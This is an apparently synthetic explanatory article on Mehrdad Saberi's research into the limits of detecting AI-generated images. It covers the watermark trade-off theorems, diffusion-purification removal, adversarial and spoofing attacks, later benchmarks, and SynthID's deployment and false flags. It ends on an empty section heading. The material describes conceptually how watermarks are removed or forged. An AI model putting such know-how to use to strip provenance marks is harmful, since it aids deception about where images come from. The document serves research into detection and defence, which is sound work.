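# Mehrdad Saberi on the limits of detecting and watermarking AI-generated images

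## Saberi's question and the trade-off theorem for watermarks

Mehrdad Saberi is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies image generators and the reliability of machine-learning systems. He is the lead author of *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on whether software can tell AI-generated images from real ones when somebody tries to defeat it. He and his colleagues attacked the two main detection methods, hidden watermarks and trained classifiers, and proved a mathematical limit for each. They concluded that designing a robust watermark is "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task".

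According to Saberi's CV, he took a degree in computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran between 2018 and 2022 and began his PhD at Maryland in January 2023. His supervisor is Soheil Feizi, an associate professor who lists the limits of detection and watermarking among his research themes in *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*. Earlier, at Sharif and during a summer at EPFL in Lausanne, Saberi worked on adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on deliberately altered images so that small alterations no longer cause errors. Feizi's group, the Reliable AI Lab, still listed Saberi as a PhD student on its web page, *The Lab & Beyond*, in June 2026.

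### How detection works

A classifier-based detector is a model trained to predict from the image alone whether an AI made it. It needs no help from the company that built the generator. A watermark is a signal that the developer must hide in the image during or after generation so that a matching detector can find it later.

Many watermarks are strings of bits. An encoder alters the pixels slightly so that a matching decoder can read the string back. The decoder returns some string for every image, marked or not, so the detector counts how many bits match the secret string and flags the image if the count reaches a threshold. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work through the case of a 32-bit mark in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. Each bit read from an unmarked image has a one-half probability of matching, so a threshold of 23 matching bits flags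 about one unmarked image in a hundred by chance.

Developers can add a watermark to a finished image or build it into the generation process. Google DeepMind adds its deployed watermark to finished images so that the same marking tool works with any generator, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). TreeRing alters the sampling process of a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The two approaches can change an image by very different amounts. Saberi and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) between marked images and their unmarked counterparts. It was 4.19 for RivaGAN, 5.54 for DwtDctSvd, 5.59 for DwtDct and 7.26 for WatermarkDM, all of which they call low-perturbation watermarks. They call StegaStamp, at 17.40, and TreeRing, at 117.58, high-perturbation watermarks.

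A watermark detector's evasion error is the share of watermarked images that it reports as unmarked, and its spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it reports as watermarked. Raising the detection threshold lowers the spoofing error but raises the evasion error. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

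In 2023 companies and governments were leaning towards watermarks. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to watermark their generated images, and in October a White House executive order asked agencies to report on ways of labelling synthetic content, including watermarks. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field, why the alternatives looked worse. Early generators left visible faults, such as badly drawn hands, but newer ones mostly do not, so a classifier trained on old output becomes less accurate on new output. Nobody can guarantee a classifier's false-alarm rate in advance, whereas a watermark's follows from the coin-flip arithmetic above. Classifiers' reported error rates seldom fall below one in a thousand, and OpenAI withdrew its own classifier for AI-written text because of poor accuracy. Keeping a record of everything a model produces would avoid guesswork,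 but it takes a lot of storage, exposes private use and cannot cover open-source models. Saberi and colleagues also thought watermarking was becoming the more sensible choice, and they asked how well it would hold up against an attacker.

### The theorem

Their first result uses an attack called diffusion purification, which other researchers had devised as a defence to remove the small alterations that fool classifiers. The attacker shrinks an image's pixel values slightly, adds random Gaussian noise, and has a diffusion model remove the noise. If the noise has overwhelmed the watermark, the model is unlikely to restore it.

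Theorem 1 puts a floor under the errors of any detector that faces images treated in this way:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√2 · √(1 − ᾱ)) )

- e₀ is the evasion error on watermarked images after purification.
- e₁ is the spoofing error on unmarked images, also after purification.
- ᾱ sets the amount of noise. The attacker multiplies the image by √ᾱ and adds noise of variance 1 − ᾱ to every pixel value, so ᾱ near 1 is a light touch and ᾱ near 0 leaves almost pure noise.
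- W is the Wasserstein distance between the collection of unmarked images and the collection of marked ones. It is the least average change, in ℓ2 distance, that would turn one collection into the other.
- erf is the Gauss error function, which climbs from 0 at zero to about 0.995 at two.

If W is zero, the floor is 1. A detector can reach a total error of 1 without looking at the image, either by tossing a coin, which makes each error rate one half, or by calling everything unmarked. A floor near 1 therefore means that detection has failed, while a floor near 0 makes an excellent detector possible.

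The proof begins with one marked image and one unmarked image a distance d apart. The attacker's noise turns each into a distribution of possible noisy images, and the two distributions overlap. Total variation measures their separation as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For two Gaussian distributions of equal width, it equals the erf expression above, with d in place of W.

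To go from one pair to whole collections, Saberi and colleagues pair marked with unmarked images so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This smallest average is W. The erf curve bends downwards, so its average value over all the pairs is at most its value at the average distance (Jensen's inequality). The total variation between the two noisy collections is therefore at most erf evaluated at W.

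Any detector flags some set of images, which includes a share 1 − e₀ of the marked images and a share e₁ of the unmarked ones. The gap between those shares cannot exceed the total variation, so e₀ + e₁ must be at least 1 minus the total variation. So far, this is proved only for noisy images.

The remaining step is denoising. The denoiser receives only the noisy image, so running it and then the detector is just another test on the noisy image, and the limit already covers all such tests. This holds for any denoiser, because no later processing can restore a difference that the noise has erased. Saberi and colleagues point out that a better denoiser helps the attacker, who can then add more noise and still end up with a presentable picture.

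The argument applies to any detector, even one that holds the secret key and has unlimited computing power. The result is therefore a limit on watermarking itself, not just on the products of 2023.

### How high the floor is

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on W and ᾱ. Saberi and colleagues plot their bound for a noise schedule that, over the usual thousand steps, gives ᾱ of about 0.68 at t = 0.2, a fifth of the way to pure noise. Their main experiment also uses this setting.

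With W = 1, the argument of erf is 0.8246 / (2.828 × 0.5657), or 0.515, and erf(0.515) is about 0.53. The detector's two error rates must therefore add up to at least about 0.47. A detector at this floor might miss 37 percent of purified marked images and wrongly flag 10 percent of purified real ones, which would make it useless for most purposes.

The measured distance for RivaGAN is W = 4.19, which raises the argument to 2.16 and lowers the floor to about 0.002. The theorem therefore allows a detector that misses one purified image in a thousand and falsely flags one in a thousand. For the two DwtDct methods, the floor is about 0.00005. Adding more noise raises the floor. For RivaGAN, it reaches about 0.05 at t = 0.3 and 0.35 at t = 0.5, but Saberi and colleagues warn that t = 0.3 may already alter images too much for some uses.

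The measured distance is only an upper limit on W, because it pairs each marked image with its own original, and another pairing might give a smaller average distance. Finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation, and Saberi and colleagues did not attempt it. The true floor may therefore be higher than 0.002, though nobody has shown how much higher. Different photographs usually lie far apart, which is some reason to doubt that re-pairing would reduce the distance much.

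A mark with W = 1 would be very faint. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values. If those run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.6 of one brightness level out of 255, roughly the size of a rounding error. RivaGAN's 4.19 comes to about 2.4 levels. A person can't see either change, but the second, summed over all the pixel values, gives an ideal detector a strong signal. At ᾱ = 0.68, the shrunken mark is about six times as long as the noise's standard deviation in any one direction.

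The theorem's lower bound on detection error is small at the distances Saberi and colleagues publish and the noise level they mostly use, although they call it considerable for real-world distances. In their experiments, purification erases these watermarks far more thoroughly than the theorem requires. The most likely reason is that actual decoders perform much worse than the ideal detector in the proof. If so, the theorem leaves open whether a better decoder could recover watermarks that current ones miss.

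Both errors in the theorem are measured on purified images, so e₁, the spoofing error, is the rate of false alarms on real photographs that somebody has run through a diffusion model. When W is small, the theorem rules out a detector that can tell purified fakes from purified photographs. It does not rule out one that flags every image bearing traces of purification. Such a detector could in principle catch all the purified fakes and still leave ordinary photographs alone. Its spoofing error would be very high, but few photographs have been purified, so a newspaper checking untouched pictures might hardly notice.

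When W is large, as it is for StegaStamp and TreeRing, the floor is effectively zero, and Saberi and colleagues call the bound vacuous. They defeated these two watermarks with a substitute classifier instead. They also extend the theorem to noise added in a latent space, the compressed representation in which many diffusion models work, with W measured in that space. There, StegaStamp moves an image by 118.17 and TreeRing by 52.81, the reverse of their order in pixels. Whether a watermark counts as faint therefore depends partly on where the attacker adds the noise. The bound is no stronger for the low-perturbation watermarks in latent space, since their distances there range from 5.47 to 13.84.

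### Other proofs that watermarks can fail

Zhao and colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time. Their attack is the same in outline: add noise to an image or to its latent representation, then regenerate it. They assume that the marked version of every image lies within a distance Δ of the original, and they show that after the attack any detector with false-positive rate ε₁ has a false-negative rate of at least

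Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the size of the noise, and L measures how far the latent representation stretches the mark (L = 1 if the noise is added directly to the pixels). Zhao and colleagues call a false positive a type I error, while Saberi and colleagues use that term for evasion.

The two theorems give nearly the same bound. At the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two errors, the curve of Zhao and colleagues gives 1 − erf(LΔ / (2√2·σ)), which is Saberi's floor with Δ in place of W, once σ is adjusted for the shrinking of the image. Zhao and colleagues assume a limit that holds for every image, which gives them a guarantee for every image. Saberi and colleagues need only a limit on the average over collections, so their bound can still cover a scheme that marks a few images heavily and most of them faintly.

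The curve is also more useful to anyone running a detector, who has to fix the false-alarm rate first. Zhao and colleagues plot it for noise of σ = 1.16Δ, where a detector allowed 1 percent false alarms must miss about 93 percent of the marked images. For a RivaGAN-sized mark in pixel space, though, σ would have to be nearly 4.9 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and little of the picture would survive. Their second theorem concerns image quality. If a denoiser can restore the unmarked image from that much noise, it can restore the marked one almost as reliably, but only experiments can show whether any denoiser can. In both theorems, therefore, the noise needed for a strong guarantee grows with the mark, and the picture degrades before the noise reaches that level.

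Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, avoid that obstacle by dropping the requirement that the mark be small. They object that Saberi's condition is stringent, since the marked and unmarked collections have to be close even for a single secret key. Their attacker needs a "quality oracle", which scores how well an output answers the prompt, and a "perturbation oracle", which makes small random changes and has a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the marked output, keeping each one that doesn't lower the score.

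The attack is a random walk among good outputs. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small fraction of all good outputs, so if the walk is long enough that its endpoint no longer depends on its starting point, it almost certainly ends on an output the detector does not flag. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

Most of the dispute about this argument concerns the second tool. The walk must be able to reach most of the good outputs in a feasible number of steps, which is an assumption for images. Zhang and colleagues defend it by noting that watermarking also requires many good outputs to choose from, so a prompt with only one right answer leaves no way to add a watermark. They also expect better models to favour the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user asks a very capable model for an answer that also satisfies an arbitrary numerical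 condition so strict that only one good answer is likely to meet it. The model then has no alternative answers to choose from, so it cannot embed a watermark.

A more practical reservation is that the walk preserves the image's quality but not necessarily its content. The attacker may end with a different picture that answers the prompt equally well. That is enough for someone who wants any convincing image of a flooded street, but this theorem offers less than Saberi's to someone who needs to preserve one particular fabricated scene.

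Later work has removed some of the assumptions for narrower families of watermark. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves limits, without assuming oracles, for marks built on pseudorandom codes, a cryptographic construction. It shows that the robustness already achieved for such marks is the best possible when an attacker tampers with each symbol independently. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) studies regeneration by an attacker who passes the image back through the same generator, under a limit on how much the result may differ. It examines when one detector can withstand a whole family of such attacks.

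### Watermarks with a guarantee

Some watermarks are proven to survive attacks, which seems at first to contradict the trade-off theorem. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built the first image watermark with a guarantee against both removal and forgery. Their detector makes 10,000 copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, decodes the bits from every copy, and takes the median share that match the watermark. If the median is at least 0.83, it reports a watermark.

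The guarantee relies on the same overlap between Gaussian clouds that Saberi and colleagues exploit. If an attacker moves the image by less than a distance R, the cloud of noisy copies moves only a little, so the median score after the attack cannot fall below a certain lower percentile of the scores before it. If that percentile is still above the threshold, no change smaller than R can remove the mark, even when the attacker knows the key and the decoder. An upper percentile gives the matching guarantee against forgery.

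Purification falls outside the robustness guarantees because it changes the image much more than they cover. Jiang and colleagues tested 128 × 128 images with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and required 99.9 percent confidence. With 10,000 copies, those settings cannot certify a distance much beyond 0.32, or less than half a brightness level per pixel value. Saberi and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.10 for RivaGAN images purified at t = 0.2. On a 256 × 256 image, that corresponds to a distance of about 22, or about 13 levels per value. The proofs of robustness and the proofs of removal can both be correct because they concern attackers of quite different strength.

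Newer guarantees have the same form. *Spread them Apart* (2025), for instance, covers additive removal attacks up to a fixed size. Zhang and colleagues call watermarks that resist only a specified set of changes "weak" and exclude them from their impossibility proof. They consider weak watermarks useful for purposes such as keeping AI-made pictures out of training data or making misinformation more expensive to produce, but do not expect them to stop a determined attacker.

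## Tests of watermark removal

The trade-off theorem allows for a detector that can read faint watermarks even after purification, so only experiments can show how well existing detectors perform. Saberi and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and prepared marked versions with each method, using 64-bit keys. TreeRing marks images as it generates them, so the team generated its marked images from captions based on the ImageNet labels. They then purified images at several noise levels and measured how well each watermark's own detector could still distinguish marked images from unmarked ones.

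| Watermark | Average change to the image (ℓ2) | AUROC at t = 0.1 | AUROC at t = 0.2 | AUROC at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

At t = 0.2, the main setting, detectors for the four low-perturbation watermarks did little better than guessing, while those for StegaStamp and TreeRing worked almost as well as before the attack. Saberi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each watermark changes the image.

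The size of the change a watermark makes separates the two groups well but predicts little within them. RivaGAN makes the smallest change of the six methods, yet it kept a higher score than either DwtDct method. TreeRing's change is almost seven times as large as StegaStamp's, but their scores were nearly equal at t = 0.2. No method in the table has a change between 7.26 and 17.40, so the experiment can't show the size at which resistance begins.

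The ℓ2 distance also measures different things in different methods. StegaStamp adds its mark to a finished picture, and a distance of 17.40 comes to about 10 brightness levels per pixel value in a 256 × 256 image. People can see the mark. *SynthID-Image* reports that when Google DeepMind asked human raters to look for flaws, StegaStamp produced more than any of the other seven watermarks in the study. With TreeRing, the distance is between two somewhat different pictures, and the marked one is not necessarily worse.

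For a mark of RivaGAN's measured size, the theorem would allow an AUROC above 0.9999 at t = 0.2, but the actual detector scored 0.62. Saberi and colleagues tried simple repairs before detection: blurring the purified images, compressing them or purifying them again. Each lowered RivaGAN's score slightly. A decoder trained on purified images would be a harder test of whether any signal remains.

The high scores also call for caution. The DeepMind team found AUROC too insensitive for practical use, because it averages over every possible threshold, while a large service has to keep false alarms far below 1 percent. With 100 unmarked images, the lowest measurable false-alarm rate above zero is 1 percent. Despite its score of 0.97, StegaStamp could therefore lose many detections at the thresholds a company would choose.

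### The cost in image quality

Saberi and colleagues write in their abstract that purification defeats faint watermarks with "minimal" changes to images. Their quality measurements support this only in part. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average pixel error in decibels, with higher values for smaller errors. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical images score 1. At t = 0.2, images from most watermarking methods had a PSNR of about 26 decibels and an SSIM of about 0.72, while TreeRing's had 28.3 decibels and 0.86.

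Purification at this level changes a RivaGAN image about five times as much as the watermark did, which is hard to call minimal. However, both measures compare the image with its original point by point. If the denoiser replaces one plausible patch of grass with another, the score falls, but a viewer who has never seen the original may notice nothing, and someone spreading a fake photograph rarely needs to preserve such details.

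The results at t = 0.1 support the authors' case. The images kept about 30 decibels and an SSIM of about 0.83, yet the detectors for RivaGAN and both DwtDct methods had already failed. WatermarkDM still scored 0.88, and MBRS, another watermark the team tested, scored 0.91 before falling to 0.61 at t = 0.2. The damage an attacker must accept therefore varies even among faint watermarks.

### Attacks on the stronger marks

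For StegaStamp and TreeRing, Saberi and colleagues trained a stand-in classifier to recognise marked images, then used it to find small changes that would mislead the real detector. When they limited the change in any pixel value to 2/255, or two brightness levels, TreeRing's AUROC fell to 0.14. StegaStamp's was still 1.00 at 4/255 and 0.92 at 8/255. It fell to chance level only at 12/255, where they warn that the damage may be visible.

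The watermark that best survived purification was thus the easier of the two to defeat this way. A watermark that changes the image a lot withstands random noise, but it gives no protection if its pattern is easy to learn. Saberi and colleagues therefore say that a good watermark should both change the image enough and resist simple classifiers.

A score of 0.14 is worse than guessing and means that marked images usually scored lower than unmarked ones. This happened because the team altered both groups, lowering the scores of marked images and raising those of unmarked ones. The figure therefore reflects both removal and forgery, and probably overstates the effect of removal alone.

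Saberi and colleagues also tested a partial defence, purifying the attacked images before running the detector. Purification removes the attacker's small alterations and leaves the watermark. It raised TreeRing's AUROC from 0.04 to 0.89 at a perturbation size of 4/255, but the score recovered only to 0.53 at 8/255 and 0.07 at 12/255. For StegaStamp, purification raised the score slightly at 12/255, from 0.49 to 0.57, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.88 at 4/255.

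Cleaning would also take a lot of computation. Each cleaning requires running a diffusion model, and the DeepMind team expects services to check images for watermarks several orders of magnitude more often than they add them.

### Later benchmarks and a competition

Newer tests use stricter thresholds and broadly agree with the 2023 results. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible watermarks, measures how many marked images a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only one unmarked image in 10,000. Among watermarks added to finished images, StegaStamp is the most robust overall, but it distorts images much more visibly than its rivals. Regeneration attacks, which include purification, damage the watermarks most in the benchmark.

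*WARP* also found that watermarks built into the generation process, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, hold up much better against regeneration. TreeRing also embeds its mark during generation. Strengthening a mark added afterwards requires disturbing the picture more, whereas a generator can embed a stronger mark by producing a different picture of equal quality.

Whether StegaStamp ranks first depends on the attacker. In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest called "Erasing the Invisible", which had two tracks with 300 watermarked images each. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) says that contestants in one track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its settings, while those in the other knew nothing about it. The organisers scored entries on watermark removal, measured at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent,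 and on the quality of the resulting images. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the entry that came fifth among 65 participants removed StegaStamp from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. A benchmark of general-purpose attacks can therefore make a watermark look much safer than it is against attackers who prepare for that specific watermark.

In DeepMind's tests, StegaStamp's detector caught only about 25 percent of marked images after ordinary spatial edits such as rotation, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

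### SynthID's design and adoption

Saberi and colleagues tested no proprietary watermark in commercial use, although Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had used open-source DwtDct-type methods. SynthID is the most important watermark for judging their results today. DeepMind announced it in August 2023 as a trial for some of Google's cloud customers, and by 19 May 2026 Google had used it to mark more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining SynthID*.

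That same day OpenAI adopted it for images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. Google fully released its detector in October 2026 and said that it would cover Apple's models "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Anthropic does not take part, and the detector cannot recognise images from generators outside the scheme (The Next Web, *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*). Google has also become more dependent on the hidden mark, because since August 2026 it has let users remove the visible label from AI content while keeping SynthID (Bonk, 2026, *Google Will Now Allow Users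 To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*).

SynthID's encoder and decoder are neural networks. During training, the developers edit the marked images in many ways so that the decoder learns to find the signal after editing, and they limit how visible the mark may become. The decoder scores whether a watermark is present and reads a hidden message, which can identify the company or product that made the image. In SynthID-O, the version offered to partners, the message is 136 bits long in a 512 × 512 image. Because the two tasks are separate, the decoder can recognise a marked image even when the message is too damaged to read.

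The SynthID team put invisibility first. Team members compared marked and unmarked images side by side and could zoom in. The goal was for them to pick out the marked image no more than 40 to 60 percent of the time. This requirement leaves some content without a usable mark. In *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), Google warned that some AI edits, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to label and detect.

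DeepMind can retrain the decoder to counter a new attack, but a new encoder cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation, so a weakness in an old mark may last as long as those pictures do.

### How well SynthID holds up

DeepMind tested SynthID-O on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 common edits, including compression, colour filters, added text and rotation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it detected 99.98 percent of marked images when the strength of each edit varied at random. In the hardest case, combinations of edits at full strength, SynthID-O detected 98.06 percent of marked images and the next best system, Meta's WAM, detected 55.96 percent.

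The result is impressive because SynthID-O also had the fewest visible flaws in the rater study. A well-trained encoder and decoder can evidently make a faint mark much more robust than the methods of 2023 did. But people make these 30 edits for ordinary reasons, while Saberi's experiments concern someone trying to remove the watermark. DeepMind makes a weaker claim about that case. Its team writes that "perfect security is impossible" and that it tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. The team tested SynthID against weak regeneration models, and its stated goal is to stop outsiders from removing marks at scale, not to stop a determined attacker who has obtained the model.

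Outside researchers have broken SynthID in small or partial tests. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports a method that worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. The title overstates the result, since an attack with that success rate may still leave many images watermarked. *MarkNull* (2026) found that SynthID withstood one simpler attack but failed against more advanced ones on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator.

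Twenty images are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the *MarkNull* team had to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each watermark was still there. Gemini's answers have not always been consistent. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it repeatedly about a photograph of a crying woman that the White House had doctored and posted. Gemini first reported traces of Google's AI tools, then called the picture authentic, and in a third test said that Google's AI had not made it. The inconsistency may come from how the chatbot handles the detector's output rather than from the watermark, but an outsider who can only ask Gemini cannot tell.

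Evidence from pictures in circulation is more favourable to watermarking. The Next Web reported that a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell kept its SynthID mark through screenshots and resharing on several platforms. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined images posted to X, which strips the signed metadata that OpenAI also attaches. The study detected no metadata in any image it checked, but it found SynthID marks in OpenAI images posted from 25 April 2026 onwards. The detector flagged none of the study's non-AI images, although the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) later found that Google's tool flagged some apparently real images.

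The X study cannot show how often the watermark survives. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, and most of the AI images in the sample had never carried it, so a negative result could mean either that the watermark had been lost or that the image never had one. The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's public checking tool, which does not report whether OpenAI's tools made an image when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

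## Forged watermarks and detectors that need no watermark

A missing watermark proves little, and a detected one is good evidence that AI made an image only if nobody can add the mark to an image that AI didn't make. Saberi and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge the watermarks they tested. In what they call a spoofing attack, the attacker obtains a mark from the watermarking system and adds it to a real photograph, which the detector then reports as AI-generated. The attacker must be able to use the system but does not need to know how it works.

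Saberi and colleagues were mainly concerned about harm to the developer of the image generator. Someone could add the developer's watermark to an obscene photograph, and the developer's detector would then wrongly flag the photograph as its model's output. They expected developers to lose trust and money and to get bad publicity from such cases.

The attack lowered both AUROC and the detection rate at low false-alarm rates for every watermark tested. RivaGAN resisted best, but even at strict thresholds some photographs with a forged RivaGAN mark passed as AI output. A strict threshold protects less well against forgery than against chance matches, because a copied mark may match almost as well as an original.

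The paper doesn't explain RivaGAN's advantage. RivaGAN's marks may depend more on the picture they were made for, since a pattern fitted to one image should be harder to move to another. Alternatively, robustness may make forgery easier, because a decoder that can find a mark after heavy editing may also find it after somebody has moved it to a different picture. Purification easily erased RivaGAN's mark, which would fit the second explanation, but a single method is weak evidence.

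Forging a watermark requires more of an attacker than removing one. Purification can remove a watermark without access to the watermarking system, but it did not consistently make unmarked images look marked. Only a small share of possible images match a given key, so random changes are unlikely to produce a match. A forger needs a sample of the mark, but anyone can get marked images from a public image generator. Saberi and colleagues therefore list resistance to transferred marks as a property of a good watermark.

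### False flags without an attacker

Detectors also flag real pictures when nobody has tried to fool them. In October 2026 Full Fact reported that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five apparently real images posted by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault.

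Two weeks earlier, Google had opened a website where anyone can check an image or video for the watermark. According to Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, it recognises only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools. If a public tool wrongly flags a real photograph, it can embarrass a developer and also give anyone who dislikes the photograph an official-looking reason to call it fake.

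The label "made or edited" also covers both fully generated images and edited photographs. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini chatbot, a detected watermark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. Since February 2025, Google has added SynthID to photographs that people alter with one of the generative tools in Google Photos. A photograph of a real event can therefore carry a genuine mark because somebody replaced the sky. A reader who takes the label to mean that the event never happened would be wrong, even though the detector is correct.

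The help page is less careful about negative results. It says that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not make or edit the file, but it also warns that repeated alterations can make a mark undetectable.

Chatbots can also introduce errors. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when its staff checked two files in one Gemini chat, the result for the first could carry over to the second. Gemini reported that a real image was AI-made after checking an AI-made one, and it missed the watermark in a video after checking an unmarked image. Several staff members reproduced the problem with different files. Lead Stories suspected that the problem arose because Google built the detector into a chatbot, whereas OpenAI offers a separate tool.

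Novak found a different fault when he asked Gemini about a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Google's tools had generated the whole picture, but Gemini answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. The watermark may well have worked, since Gemini did report some use of AI, but the explanation was misleading.

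### A limit on classifier-based detectors

A classifier-based detector avoids the problem of forged watermarks because it does not look for watermarks. It converts an image into a list of numbers that describe it, called features, and uses them to decide whether an AI made the image. Saberi and colleagues extended their watermark proof to such detectors and found a trade-off between accurately separating real images from fake ones and giving consistent answers when the features change slightly.

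They call a detector (σ, α)-robust if random noise of size σ, added to an image's features, leaves its answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − α. This must hold for real and fake images and for both possible answers. With α = 0.01, for instance, noise may change at most 1 percent of the answers in each group.

Theorem 2 limits how well such a detector can perform:

AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2(1 − α))

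For Gaussian noise, ψ = erf( W / (2√2·σ) ). W is again a Wasserstein distance, but here it measures the least average change that would turn the features of real images into those of fake ones.

The proof starts with the noisy features. Noise makes the two collections harder to tell apart, and the argument behind the watermark theorem shows that the total variation between them is at most ψ. So at any threshold, the share of fakes the detector catches can exceed the share of real images it wrongly flags by at most ψ. The best curve within this limit starts at a detection rate of ψ with no false alarms, rises by the same amount as the false-alarm rate, and levels off at 1. The area under it, or AUROC, is ½ + ψ − ψ²/2.

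That result applies to noisy features, but the theorem is about ordinary images. A robust detector, whose answers noise seldom changes, cannot do much better without noise than with it. Saberi and colleagues show that its AUROC on ordinary images is at most the noisy AUROC divided by 1 − α, plus α. Substituting the area from the previous step gives the theorem.

Suppose α = 0.01 and W = 1.35σ, so the two collections lie a little more than one noise width apart. The argument of erf is 1.35/2.828, or 0.477, and ψ is about 0.50. The cap on noisy features is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.875. The allowance for changed answers raises the cap to about 0.89, and no detector that steady can score higher on these images, however it is trained.

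As generators improve, the features of fake images move closer to those of real ones and W falls. If W drops to 0.5σ, the cap falls to about 0.69. If the two collections become identical, the cap falls to about 0.52, which is close to random guessing. When W is above roughly 2.6σ, the formula gives a number greater than 1, so it places no limit on the detector.

The cap also depends heavily on α. In the example above, allowing noise to change 5 percent of the answers raises the cap from 0.89 to 0.97, and at 10 percent the theorem sets no limit. The condition is also stricter than the definition suggests, because the definition describes a detector with a single yes-or-no rule, while AUROC covers every threshold and the proof requires the answers to stay steady at each of them. A detector set to flag only its few most suspicious images would have to keep flagging 99 percent of those after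 the noise.

A detector can avoid the cap in Theorem 2 if it is fragile, meaning that small changes to an image can change its answer. Such a detector can have near-perfect scores on untouched images. The watermark theorem is stricter because it limits every detector once the attacker has purified the images.

Because W and σ are both measured in the detector's own features, designers could also raise the cap by finding features that separate real from fake images more widely, relative to the noise the detector has to withstand. Multiplying all the features by ten doesn't help, because the distance and the noise needed for the same robustness grow together. The theorem therefore sets a limit for a given choice of features and leaves open whether a better choice exists.

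The amount of noise a detector should withstand depends on how far an attacker can move its features. Saberi and colleagues looked for small changes to face images that would shift the features of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, by a chosen distance. They found that small changes could produce large shifts. A detector may therefore need to tolerate a lot of noise in its features to resist edits that people would hardly notice.

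### The FaceForensics++ experiment

To see whether the trade-off appears in practice, Saberi and colleagues used FaceForensics++, a research collection of 1,000 video sequences with manipulated faces. They chose two kinds of manipulation: FaceSwap, which uses conventional computer graphics, and DeepFakes, which uses a trained model. They took five frames from each video, cropped them to the face, and put all of each person's images in either the training set or the test set. Each training set held 4,316 original images and about 3,500 manipulated ones.

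The team built detectors on ResNet-18 and on VGG-16, an older and larger network. In each, they fixed the earlier layers, which produce the features, and trained the last two blocks of layers to classify the images. During training they added Gaussian noise to the features, with a standard deviation ranging from 0 to 20 across detectors. They then measured how much noise was needed to change 1 percent of each trained detector's classifications, using ten random noise samples per image.

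Detectors trained with more noise withstood more noise but had lower AUROC on the test images. This pattern held over five independent trials with both networks and both kinds of manipulation.

In this experiment, the researchers added random noise to the deepfake detectors' internal features, not to the pictures. They did not attack the detectors by searching for an alteration that would fool them, as they had done with StegaStamp and TreeRing. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy detectors lose in gaining robustness to random noise, but not how easily someone could get a fake past them.

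It also supports the direction of the effect in Theorem 2 more than the exact cap, which nobody can check without estimating W for each detector. Heavy noise makes almost any classifier harder to train, so some loss of accuracy was likely even without the theorem. The team also fixed the layers that produce the features, so the detectors could not learn features that separate the faces more widely, which might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

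### Newer detectors under attack

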